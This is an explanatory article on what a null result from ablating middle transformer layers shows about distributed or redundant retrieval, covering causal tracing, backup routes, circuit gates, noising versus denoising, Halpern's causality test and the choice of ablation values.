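# What a null result from ablating middle layers shows about distributed or redundant retrieval in language models

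## Layers, retrieval and ablation

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. It processes that text through a stack of layers, and many models with seven or eight billion parameters have 32 of them. Researchers often use ablation to find out which layers do a given job. They replace the output of a component, such as a layer, with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, run the rest of the model as usual, and look at what goes wrong.

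Sometimes a researcher disables a band of adjacent layers, such as layers 12 to 19 of 32, and the model still names the right city or finds the right entry in a list. This is a null result, meaning that the experiment detected no effect, which is weaker than evidence that the effect is zero or negligible. Researchers often conclude that retrieval must be distributed, with many components each doing part of the work, or redundant, with two or more routes that can each produce the answer alone. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a layer does and what the model loses when a band is disabled.

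### What a layer adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position i and layer ℓ as follows, leaving out normalisation steps:

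x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Attention moves information between token positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors at the current and earlier positions. It converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, multiplying it by a weight matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Since only attention links positions, anything in the last token's vector that depends on an earlier word must have come through attention at some layer.

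In a 32-layer model, the final vector is the starting vector plus 64 additions, two per layer. A layer can remove information already in the residual stream only by adding a vector that cancels it.

The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer. It normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Much of the evidence on ablation uses the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If a model gives "Seattle" a logit of 14 and "Paris" a logit of 9, the margin is 5, and softmax makes Seattle e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as Paris. If an ablation cuts the margin to 2, Seattle is only about seven times as probable but still ranks above Paris.

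The margin is also a linear function of the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. Since the stream is a sum, each layer's addition raises or lowers the margin by a separate amount. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, gives this as a reason for preferring the margin, along with its sensitivity to partial effects that don't change the ranking of tokens.

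### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

"Retrieval" covers two tasks that depend on the layers in different ways. In the first, stored-fact retrieval, the model produces a fact held in its weights. For example, it continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", which does not appear in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) calls this parametric knowledge retrieval.

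In-context retrieval means producing information given in the prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) give the model a dictionary of eight arbitrary pairs, including "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", then ask for the value of mango. Nothing in the training data links mangoes to wood, so the weights contain only the procedure for finding the answer in the prompt.

That procedure can rely on only a few parts of the model. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes earlier work in which Wu and colleagues identified a small subset of attention heads that copy a needed token from far back in the text to the current position. Masking those heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy on long prompts, but masking other heads did not.

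Performance on the two tasks can also develop at different depths in the same model. Zeng and colleagues truncated Qwen3.5-9B, a 32-layer model, after each layer in turn and read a prediction from the remaining layers. In-context retrieval stayed at chance until the truncated model included layer 19, when it rose to 0.67 of the full model's performance above chance. Scores on six knowledge and commonsense benchmarks rose gradually with depth. Those benchmarks test more than recall, so the contrast is rough, but it is reason enough not to assume that a null result for one kind of retrieval holds for the other.

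### The usual account of stored-fact recall

Most expectations about middle layers go back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times, the first time normally. In the second run, the researchers add noise to the vectors of the subject (such as "The Space Needle"), which usually makes the answer wrong. The third run repeats the second but restores one internal state to its value from the first. The recovery in the probability of the right answer measures how much that state matters.

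Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. In practice, tracing restores several adjacent layers together, ten of them in an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), so it identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

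Geva and colleagues developed this picture into the three-stage account that most later work starts from. In their example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

1. The early and middle layers enrich the subject. As the vector at the last subject token passes up the stack, the MLPs add many associated attributes to it, well beyond the one the prompt asks for. When the researchers zeroed ten consecutive early MLPs at that token in GPT-2 XL, the share of subject-related words that they could read out of the vector fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention there cost less than 30%.
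2. The relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. Blocking the last token's view of the non-subject words, over a run of layers, cut the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%.
3. Attention at the last token extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject. This happens in the middle to upper layers, where blocking the view of the subject cut the probability by up to 60%.

The account does not cover every case, even in the models it was based on. Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL queries, all of which the model had answered correctly. The account also comes from studies in 2022 and 2023 of models that are now old and small, chiefly GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and later studies dispute parts of it. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest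 attention layers contribute more to factual recall than the MLPs do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, reject the idea that one layer or range of layers holds a given fact. An ablation study therefore cannot assume that the middle layers carry out the same stage of recall in every model. Layers 12 to 19 might carry out enrichment in one model, extraction in another, and neither in a third.

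### What happens when a band goes missing

The simplest ablation sets all sixteen attention and MLP outputs in layers 12 to 19 to zero, so layer 20 receives the residual stream exactly as it left layer 11. Other ablations replace the outputs with an average value or with values from an unrelated prompt, and some target only attention, only the MLPs or only one token position.

Whatever the band would have written is absent from the final sum. Layers 20 to 32 also compute their outputs from an altered input, so their contributions can change too. Some may shrink because they depended on the band's output, while others may grow. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found a later attention layer whose contribution to the answer increased. The observed change in the model's output is the net result of losing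 the band's output and of every later adjustment.

A model can survive the loss of a layer largely because the residual stream carries the earlier layers' output past the gap. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, which they attribute to its acting as an extension of the initial token vectors. The models tolerated changes to the middle layers far better, and across the interventions they retained 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. However, the paper measured accuracy on random stretches of text, where many next tokens can be predicted without retrieval.

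Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped runs of middle layers in the 32-layer Llama2-7B and found that performance on many benchmarks declined gradually. They also found that the vectors in the middle layers closely resemble one another, which would explain why a later layer can still use the residual stream after several layers have been skipped. They concluded that the middle layers perform different functions, even though the model can often do without some of them, because replacing these layers with copies of the centre one did much more damage than skipping them.

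These findings are much of the reason researchers ablate bands of middle layers. Removing the first layers breaks almost everything, so a failure there reveals little about retrieval in particular. A model without some of its middle layers usually remains fluent enough for a specific loss to be noticeable, and the account of Meng and colleagues predicts that it will lose stored facts. Researchers remove bands because removing a single layer can have too little effect to detect. When Zeng and colleagues removed linear-attention layers one at a time, only the first had much effect, but removing them in blocks of three showed that several others mattered too.

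### Six explanations for one flat result

Researchers have explained similar results differently. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) pruned layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B and tested it on looking up values by their keys. Accuracy fell by as much as 0.8 when they removed one of the first few layers but stayed nearly perfect when they removed later ones. They inferred that retrieval resides mainly in the early layers. Lad and colleagues, who found that models had a comparable tolerance to ablation in the middle layers, proposed that residual connections encourage redundancy, with many shallow sub-networks contributing to the output. A flat accuracy curve is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the middle layers are unimportant for the task or important but replaceable.

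Take, then, a model that answers a set of retrieval prompts as well without layers 12 to 19 as with them. Six explanations are open:

1. The ablation removed nothing relevant. The researcher may have disabled the band at the last token while the retrieval step took place at the subject, or disabled attention while the MLPs did the work.
2. The measurement was too coarse. The margin may have dropped from 5 to 2 on every prompt, and a count of right answers would not register it.
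3. The model does not use the band for this task. Retrieval may be complete before layer 12 or begin after layer 19, and it may be entirely localised there, the work of a small, identifiable set of components.
4. Later layers compensated. The band does the work in the intact model, and with the band gone, layers from 20 upwards contribute more than they otherwise would.
5. A parallel route carried the answer. Other components, already active in the intact model, can produce it without the band.
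6. The band holds only a small share of a spread mechanism. Many layers each add a little to the margin, and the loss of eight of them leaves enough.

More than one of these can hold at once, as a result from Zeng and colleagues illustrates. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model. Three out of four layers use linear attention, which compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size, and the fourth uses the ordinary kind described above. The researchers zeroed the linear-attention outputs of layers 16 to 18, left the MLPs in place, and asked the model for dictionary values. Accuracy stayed at 1.00, but the average margin fell from 23.8 to 11.6, and the share of layer 19's attention that went to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later attention layers, 23 and 27, recovered the answer. In the intact model, the output of layers 16 to 18 also affected the answer. When the researchers replaced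 that output at the last token with the output from a prompt about a different key, the model gave the other key's value in 99% of cases.

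## What each kind of mechanism predicts when a band is removed

Explanations that fit the same accuracy score can predict different changes in the margin, and a toy model makes those predictions exact. The model has 32 layers and a margin of 6 before ablation, and the researcher removes a band of four layers, 12 to 15. For now, we assume that the ablation removes the band's entire contribution, that the margin is measured without error, and that later layers do not compensate.

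| Mechanism | Loss without the band | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Localised, outside the band | 0 | 6 |
| Localised, inside the band | 6 | 0 |
| Additive: layers 8 to 19 contribute 0.5 each | 2 | 4 |
| Chain: the answer needs every layer from 8 to 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Redundant: one route in the band and one elsewhere, each enough alone | 0 | 6 |

The additive mechanism and the chain are both distributed, but neither has a spare route. The redundant mechanism loses its 6 only if the researcher removes both routes in the same run.

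A true effect of zero fits two of these accounts, that the model does not use the band or that it has another route. It counts against the additive mechanism, which predicts a loss of 2, and the chain, which predicts a loss of 6. The simplest forms of distributed retrieval predict some loss, so a null result is hard to read as a sign of distributed retrieval.

A distributed mechanism can produce a loss of exactly zero if its layers write more signal than later layers need. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how this could happen when a later component's response levels off. Suppose that layers 8 to 19 each write an equal share of a signal, and that a later layer converts the total into a margin, which reaches its maximum of 6 when any six shares are present. Removing four layers leaves eight shares, so the loss is 0. This mechanism is both distributed and redundant,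 and the margin would start to fall only when the researcher removed a seventh layer.

If the researcher measures only accuracy, the additive mechanism also produces a null result, because the correct answer ranks first until all twelve contributing layers are removed.

Even the margin can't always distinguish between mechanisms, because a backup may compensate only partly for what was removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that backups usually restore less than the original component supplied, and cites a figure of about 0.7 from McGrath and colleagues. A backup of that strength would leave the toy model with a loss of 1.8, which is hard to distinguish from the additive mechanism's 2. Either kind of mechanism could also produce the halved margin that Zeng and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-9B.

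The additive case has a close counterpart in real models. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. They found four kinds of component that each raise the logit of "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
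- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs promote many answers that suit the relation.

Most of these could not produce the answer alone, but their sum could. Removing part of an additive mechanism can also leave the margin almost unchanged. If a band held only relation heads and the chosen wrong answer were "Spain", removing the band would lower the logits of the correct and wrong answers by similar amounts.

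### How far a null result moves the odds

Bayes' theorem says how much a null result should change a researcher's mind about two hypotheses:

odds after = odds before × P(null | redundant) / P(null | not used)

Suppose ablating the band gives a null result 95% of the time when the model does not use the band (the rest are false positives), and 90% of the time when the band is one of two sufficient routes. The likelihood ratio of redundancy to non-use is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. A researcher who began with even odds would end with odds of about 0.95 to 1, which is only a slight shift against redundancy.

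The null is stronger evidence against the other hypotheses, provided that the researcher measured the margin. In the next table, four hypotheses start with equal probability. "Necessary" covers both a mechanism localised inside the band and a chain that runs through it. The assumed chances of a null on the margin are 95%, 90%, 5% and 1%, in row order. If the researcher measured accuracy instead, the chance for the additive hypothesis rises to 90% and the others stay the same. All these figures are illustrative.

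| Hypothesis | Before | After a null on the margin | After a null on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band not used | 25% | 50% | 34% |
| Redundant | 25% | 47% | 33% |
| Additive | 25% | 3% | 33% |
| Band necessary | 25% | under 1% | under 1% |

The probability of redundancy rises from 25% to 47%, and the probability of "not used" rises by slightly more. Both rise only because the other two hypotheses have become very unlikely, but a researcher who tracked only redundancy would think the experiment had supported it.

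The assumed 90% chance of a null result under redundancy is also on the high side. If backup routes often compensate only partly, so that half of all redundant mechanisms would show a detectable loss, that chance falls to about 45%. A null result then favours "not used" over redundancy by roughly two to one.

Separating the two hypotheses requires an experiment for which they predict different results. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes one, on a model whose MLP layers have an unusual design. Disabling a single unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a measure of log-probability. The researchers then removed the whole direction for that distinction from the layer's output, which removed the contribution of every unit that carried it. This harmed the predictions 148 times as much as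 removing a random direction of equal size. They concluded that the unit was redundant rather than irrelevant. The second result does show that the feature matters, but many tiny additive contributions would produce the same two results. The better evidence for redundancy is their separate finding that removing blocks of units together did more harm than removing each one separately did in total.

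### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, give these patterns exact definitions. They treat a model as a network of components in which some, the senders, feed their outputs into another, the receiver. With two senders A₁ and A₂ and a receiver B, they define three gates:

- **AND gate:** B = A₁ ∧ A₂. The receiver affects the output only if both senders are present.
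- **OR gate:** B = A₁ ∨ A₂. The receiver has its full effect if either sender is present.
- **ADDER gate:** B = A₁ + A₂. Each sender makes its own contribution, and the receiver's effect is the total.

A one-layer toy transformer with two attention heads can implement all three mechanisms: AND, OR and ADDER. Each head outputs a constant, and x is the sum of the two outputs. The receiver applies a function built from ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each head outputs 1 in the AND and OR versions, while the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version.

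| Gate | Receiver's function | Both heads | A₁ only | A₂ only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The OR row shows why null results are hard to interpret. Removing either head leaves the output at exactly 1, and the heads' effect appears only in the last column. The chain in the 32-layer example behaves like an AND gate, the two sufficient routes like an OR gate, and the twelve layers that add 0.5 each like an ADDER gate.

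Chen and colleagues then looked for the gates in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model must fill in the right name in a sentence about two people. They removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Removing two connections shifted them about as much as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. The OR result was bound to happen, because they had labelled a connection as OR when removing information through it had not shown up as important. The comparison between one and two connections is a more independent check.

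Two of their other findings help estimate how likely each explanation is before any ablation. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable routes. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds. This suggests that addition is a better first guess than redundancy for how a model combines its components, though the evidence comes from a small, old model.

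### Removing information and restoring it

An ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers can test both necessity and sufficiency with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt). In noising, they run the clean prompt but replace a component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the answer "Rome" disappears, the component was necessary. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt but replace a component's output with its output from the clean run. If "Rome" returns, that output was sufficient to restore the answer. Zeroing a band is closer to noising, since it removes information from an otherwise intact run.

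Noising misses the senders of an OR gate because the run starts with both intact, so when the researcher corrupts either A₁ or A₂, the other still delivers the answer. Denoising starts with both corrupted, so restoring either one switches the receiver on and reveals that sender. With an AND gate, noising finds both senders because corrupting either one breaks the answer, but denoising misses them because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupt. Both methods find the senders of an ADDER gate, because corrupting or restoring either one changes the total.

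Together, the two methods distinguish hypotheses that the ablation alone cannot. Suppose the corrupted run of the 32-layer model has a margin of 0, and the researcher restores only layers 12 to 15.

| Role of the band | Loss on removal | Gain on restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 0 | 0 |
| One of two sufficient routes (OR) | 0 | 6 |
| Four of twelve additive layers (ADDER) | 2 | 2 |
| Four of twelve layers, all needed at once (AND) | 6 | 0 |
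| The whole mechanism | 6 | 6 |

The mechanisms in the first two rows both predict a null result when the band is removed, but their predictions differ by the full margin when it is restored. This is why Mueller recommends that a search for causes include both removing a component's contribution when it is active and injecting it when it is not.

Restoring a layer's clean output can also bring back work done by earlier layers, because that output was computed from clean inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising shows that both are necessary, yet restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean output already reflects the head's work.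 Restoring a late part of a serial chain can succeed for the same reason, so the 0 in the AND row holds only if the later layers also need inputs that remain corrupt. A gain from restoring layers 12 to 15 would therefore show that their output is enough to produce the answer, but not that retrieval took place there.

The order of removals matters too. Many studies disable one band at a time, restoring it before disabling the next. This method never finds an OR gate, since one route is always intact. If the researcher instead leaves each component disabled when its removal seemed harmless, the first route still looks irrelevant but the second now looks essential. Chen and colleagues show that this type of search recovers one side of an OR gate, and that the search order determines which side. Two researchers could therefore locate the same retrieval step in different layers.

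### Active routes and dormant backups

In the redundant mechanism described so far, both routes operate in the intact model. In a second form of redundancy, only one route normally operates, and the other starts to contribute when the first fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this distinction between interchangeable circuits in the intact model and compensation that follows an intervention.

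Active routes may sit anywhere in the stack. A dormant backup that responds to the loss of the main route must sit later in the stack than that route, since an ablation cannot change layers that have already run. If the main route lies in layers 12 to 15, its backup lies in later layers. If the ablated band holds the backup, at least part of the main route lies before the band.

The results depend on whether the band holds the main route or the backup. If it holds the main route and the backup compensates fully, removal causes no loss and restoration gains 6, as with an active OR gate. If it holds the dormant backup, removal also causes no loss, but restoration gains nothing because the output copied from the intact run did not carry the answer. An unused band gives the same two results.

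Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They construct a case with two components, a perfect dormant backup and an irrelevant one. In the intact model, the two have matching activations, the output is equally sensitive to both, and removing either one alone has the same effect. Any importance score built from those quantities therefore rates them the same. They differ only after the main route is removed, when removing the backup does damage and removing the irrelevant component does not. GPT-2 small has heads that behave much like the backup on the task of filling in a name.

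A dormant backup also makes the hypothesis "not used" ambiguous, because the intact model does not use the band for the prompt even though the band could produce the answer. A researcher can ignore the backup when studying how the model normally retrieves a fact, but has to consider it when predicting whether disabling the main route would stop the model from producing that fact.

The evidence for active, fully sufficient routes in language models is weaker than the evidence for backups. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that generate the answer during step-by-step reasoning, some drawing on the question and others on the reasoning the model has already written. The contributions of these pathways may simply add up, and only testing each pathway alone would show that it suffices, although *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*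 cites the finding as a direct example of interchangeable circuits. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect are generally additive, so each still has a measurable effect.

Redundancy may also depend on how long a model has trained. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, reports that removing one identified part of a circuit cut the corresponding ability to a median of 5% of its normal level, while removing a random head left it at 99 to 102%. This pattern is expected if the circuit works like an AND gate, needing every part. By the end of training, however, removing any single head from the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters was not enough to meet the paper's criterion. The smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroyed an ability grew from one or two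 in small models or early in training to three in large models late in training. If this result holds up, the same ablation could reveal a retrieval step early in training and return a null later, even though the model still uses the heads.

### Causes that fail the but-for test

Philosophers and lawyers have long had the same problem with the usual "but for" test of causation, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. An ablation applies this test to part of a model. Mueller shows how the test fails with a standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test implies that neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it corresponds to two active routes.

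In a second version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller identifies it with backup heads. He says a simple ablation would reveal the main component and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup replaces only part of the main component's contribution. If it replaces all of it, the output does not change and the ablation reveals neither component.

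Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a test that handles both versions. It has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that changing the candidate while holding those facts as they actually were prevents the outcome.
3. The candidate is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

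In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. A researcher can apply the same test to a transformer by removing the band while holding the backup at its output from the intact run. The backup then cannot take over, and the loss of 6 appears.

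Holding other variables at their actual values does not help when two sufficient causes are both active. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would burn it down. Removing the lightning while holding the match at its actual state does not prevent the fire. Only a change to both prevents it, so the pair is the cause, and each member is "part of a cause". If the fire needed both, each would be a cause by itself. The wording varies between accounts. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) counts each of two arsonists as an actual cause when one match would have sufficed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes later definitions under which a cause is a necessary element of some set that suffices for the outcome. Denoising comes close to testing for that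 kind of cause.

Halpern's test helps interpret a null result mainly through its third condition, minimality. Suppose that removing layers 12 to 15 has no effect, and that removing them together with layers 20 to 23 produces the full drop of 6. The two bands could be redundant, or layers 20 to 23 could contain the entire mechanism. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also has to remove layers 20 to 23 alone. If that produces a drop of 6, the pair was not minimal and layers 12 to 15 were not part of the cause. If it produces no drop, both bands are parts of the cause.

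The condition also applies to mechanisms with more components than they need. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. No single supporter's vote decides the result, and in a two-way race eight supporters would have to switch sides to reverse it. Each supporter is still part of a cause, as is each of the twelve layers when any six are enough.

Whether a band counts as a cause depends on how finely one describes the outcome. Halpern notes that if the forest fire is more intense when both lightning and match are present, and the model includes intensity, each becomes a cause in its own right. Replacing accuracy with the margin has a similar effect, because the margin can reflect a contribution that was not needed to get the answer right. Mueller argues that continuous measures don't solve the whole problem, because a response that has levelled off will still hide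 the contribution of any one component. Halpern's definition also concerns a particular event in a particular context. A band can be a cause of the right answer to one prompt but not the next, so a general claim about a model's retrieval requires repeating the test across prompts.

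## Checking that the ablation removed the retrieval step

In the toy model, the ablation removed everything the band contributes to retrieval, but real ablations often remove less. A researcher can disable the wrong kind of component, act at the wrong token, choose the wrong layers, or insert a replacement value that still carries part of the answer. Any of these mistakes can produce a null result even when the model retrieves the answer through one localised mechanism. The opposite mistake, breaking something unrelated to retrieval, usually lowers performance, so it mostly makes positive findings less reliable.

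### What to remove, and at which tokens

Disabling whole layers at every position is the least selective option. The disabled layers can no longer move information between tokens or transform it, but everything earlier layers wrote stays in the residual stream.

If the researcher disables only attention, the band's MLPs can still produce the answer from information that has already reached each position. Geva and colleagues found that in 31.3% of their GPT-2 XL queries, at least one MLP at the last token wrote a vector whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) reports a similar test on two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM. For most languages, the MLPs at the last token extracted the answer without any attention layer having done so first. If the researcher disables only the MLPs, attention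 can still copy an answer that earlier layers have placed in the subject's vector.

Attention knockout is more selective because it cuts only chosen connections between tokens. Geva and colleagues set the match score between two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. Softmax turns that score into a weight of zero, so the later position receives nothing from the earlier one at that layer. They cut the last token's connections to the subject tokens, the non-subject tokens, and the last token itself, one set at a time, and measured the relative change in the answer's probability on about 1,200 correctly answered queries per model.

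In their follow-up tests, the effect depended heavily on which tokens they blocked. When they blocked all but one of the subject tokens in GPT-2 XL, the probability typically fell by 50 to 100% if the last subject token was blocked, but the prediction usually stayed the same if that was the token left visible. A researcher who blocked only the first tokens of "The Space Needle" would therefore probably see no effect.

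The first token of the prompt causes the opposite problem, because blocking it lowers the probability substantially whatever the word is. When the researchers left it visible, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the non-subject tokens across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. Some of the original effect therefore had little to do with the fact being tested.

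Blocking the right connection may still leave the information another route to the last token. Information about the subject can move to a word such as "located" in an early layer, and from there to the last token. Geva and colleagues list a related limitation, that information may have passed between two positions before the blocked layers begin. They blocked several layers at once to reduce the problem, but this cannot undo an earlier transfer.

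### Which layers, and when the information moves

The most common error is ablating layers that don't include the retrieval step. Disabling a band of layers stops it from adding to the residual stream, but does not erase what earlier layers wrote there. Suppose a single layer copies the answer from the subject's vector to the last token's, and the researcher disables layers 12 to 19. If the copying happens at layer 10, the answer is already in the last token's vector when the band begins. If it happens at layer 22, the subject's vector may still hold the answer when layer 22 reads it. In both cases the researcher is right to conclude that the copying happens outside the band, but has learned nothing about whether retrieval is distributed or redundant.

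The knockout experiments show that it is easy to mistime an ablation in this way. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in a window of layers centred on each layer in turn, using nine layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. The loss from blocking the non-subject tokens peaked at earlier layers than the loss from blocking the subject, so ablating one fixed band of layers could cover either peak or miss both.

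In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by replacing the subject's initial token vectors with a constant. They then restored attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of only 1.7%. Layers 15 to 23 are close to the middle of the model, so a researcher who disabled attention there, at the last token, should expect a null result, even though the model relies heavily on attention some ten layers later.

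These depths don't carry over reliably to other models. When Fierro and colleagues repeated the knockout in multilingual models, with windows covering 18% of the layers, information from the subject again reached the last token late, but information from the other tokens did not strictly come first. In EuroLLM, it peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones. They concluded that knockout alone could not establish the path the relation took.

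The width of the band also matters. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words at a single layer had no significant effect, but blocking them over nine layers did. They suggest that several layers process the relation. Another possible explanation is that the last token gets the information it missed at the blocked layer from the next one. Wider windows caused larger losses, but Geva and colleagues attribute this partly to the model becoming less able to make sense of its input, which would harm many tasks besides retrieval.

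Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that window width has a similar effect when information is restored. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL over windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately. They recommend starting with single layers, widening the window only if the effects are small, and attributing the result to the window as a whole.

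### A null result caused by early transfer

*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (Sia, Mueller and Duh, 2024) shows what happens when an ablation begins after the information has moved. The researchers gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence. The prompt used the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:", so in runs without written instructions, only the examples identified the task. The researchers masked attention to the examples from a chosen layer through the last, moving the starting layer up one layer at a time.

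In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, masking from an early layer reduced translation quality almost to zero. As the starting layer rose, quality jumped to nearly normal within a few layers. The examples were no longer needed at about layer 16 for translation into French and layer 13 for translation into English (the abstract gives a single figure of layer 14). Other models needed the examples for longer, until layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM and about layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo.

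Suppose a researcher masks the examples in Llama only at layers 17 to 24 and finds no loss. The original experiment counts against the explanation that other layers read the examples instead, because its mask ran to the final layer, so no later layer could read them. By layer 17, the vectors at the remaining positions already contained enough information about the task. Sia and colleagues call the later attention redundant because the model no longer needs it, not because the model has two routes that can each identify the task.

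The first preprint of the study adds an example of information that can still move after the ablated layer. In it, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) also disabled all attention in one layer at a time. In the older Llama 7B, quality dipped when the disabled layer was around 15 to 18, close to where the examples were having their effect. In GPT-Neo, disabling any single layer from about layer 15 upwards did little harm. But masking the examples from layer 15 to the end reduced quality, and performance did not level off until masking started at about layer 25. Attention to the examples therefore still mattered in this part of the model, and disabling one layer probably did little harm because neighbouring layers could also attend to the examples.

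Layer 14 is not a general threshold for in-context retrieval. A model needs one broad property of the examples to recognise that the task is translation, but it needs a particular item to look up a value. In the dictionary task of Zeng and colleagues, performance stayed at chance until layer 19 of a different 32-layer model.

### What to put in the band's place

After choosing which components, tokens and layers to ablate, the researcher still needs a value to replace the original activations. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the model was using about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts information that makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or puts them in a state that never arose in training. A test of whether the model needs the band should measure the effect of deletion with as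 little spoofing as possible.

They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial if it is not. Among total ablations, they look for the one that harms the model least. For a constant a put in the component's place, the loss is

Δ(a) = E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

where X is a prompt, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X; a) is its prediction with the constant inserted, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over prompts. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes Δ(a) smallest, which the researchers find by gradient descent. If the replacement instead comes from randomly chosen prompts, the expected loss is an average of Δ(a) over those values, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any loss above Δ(a*) must therefore come from spoofing.

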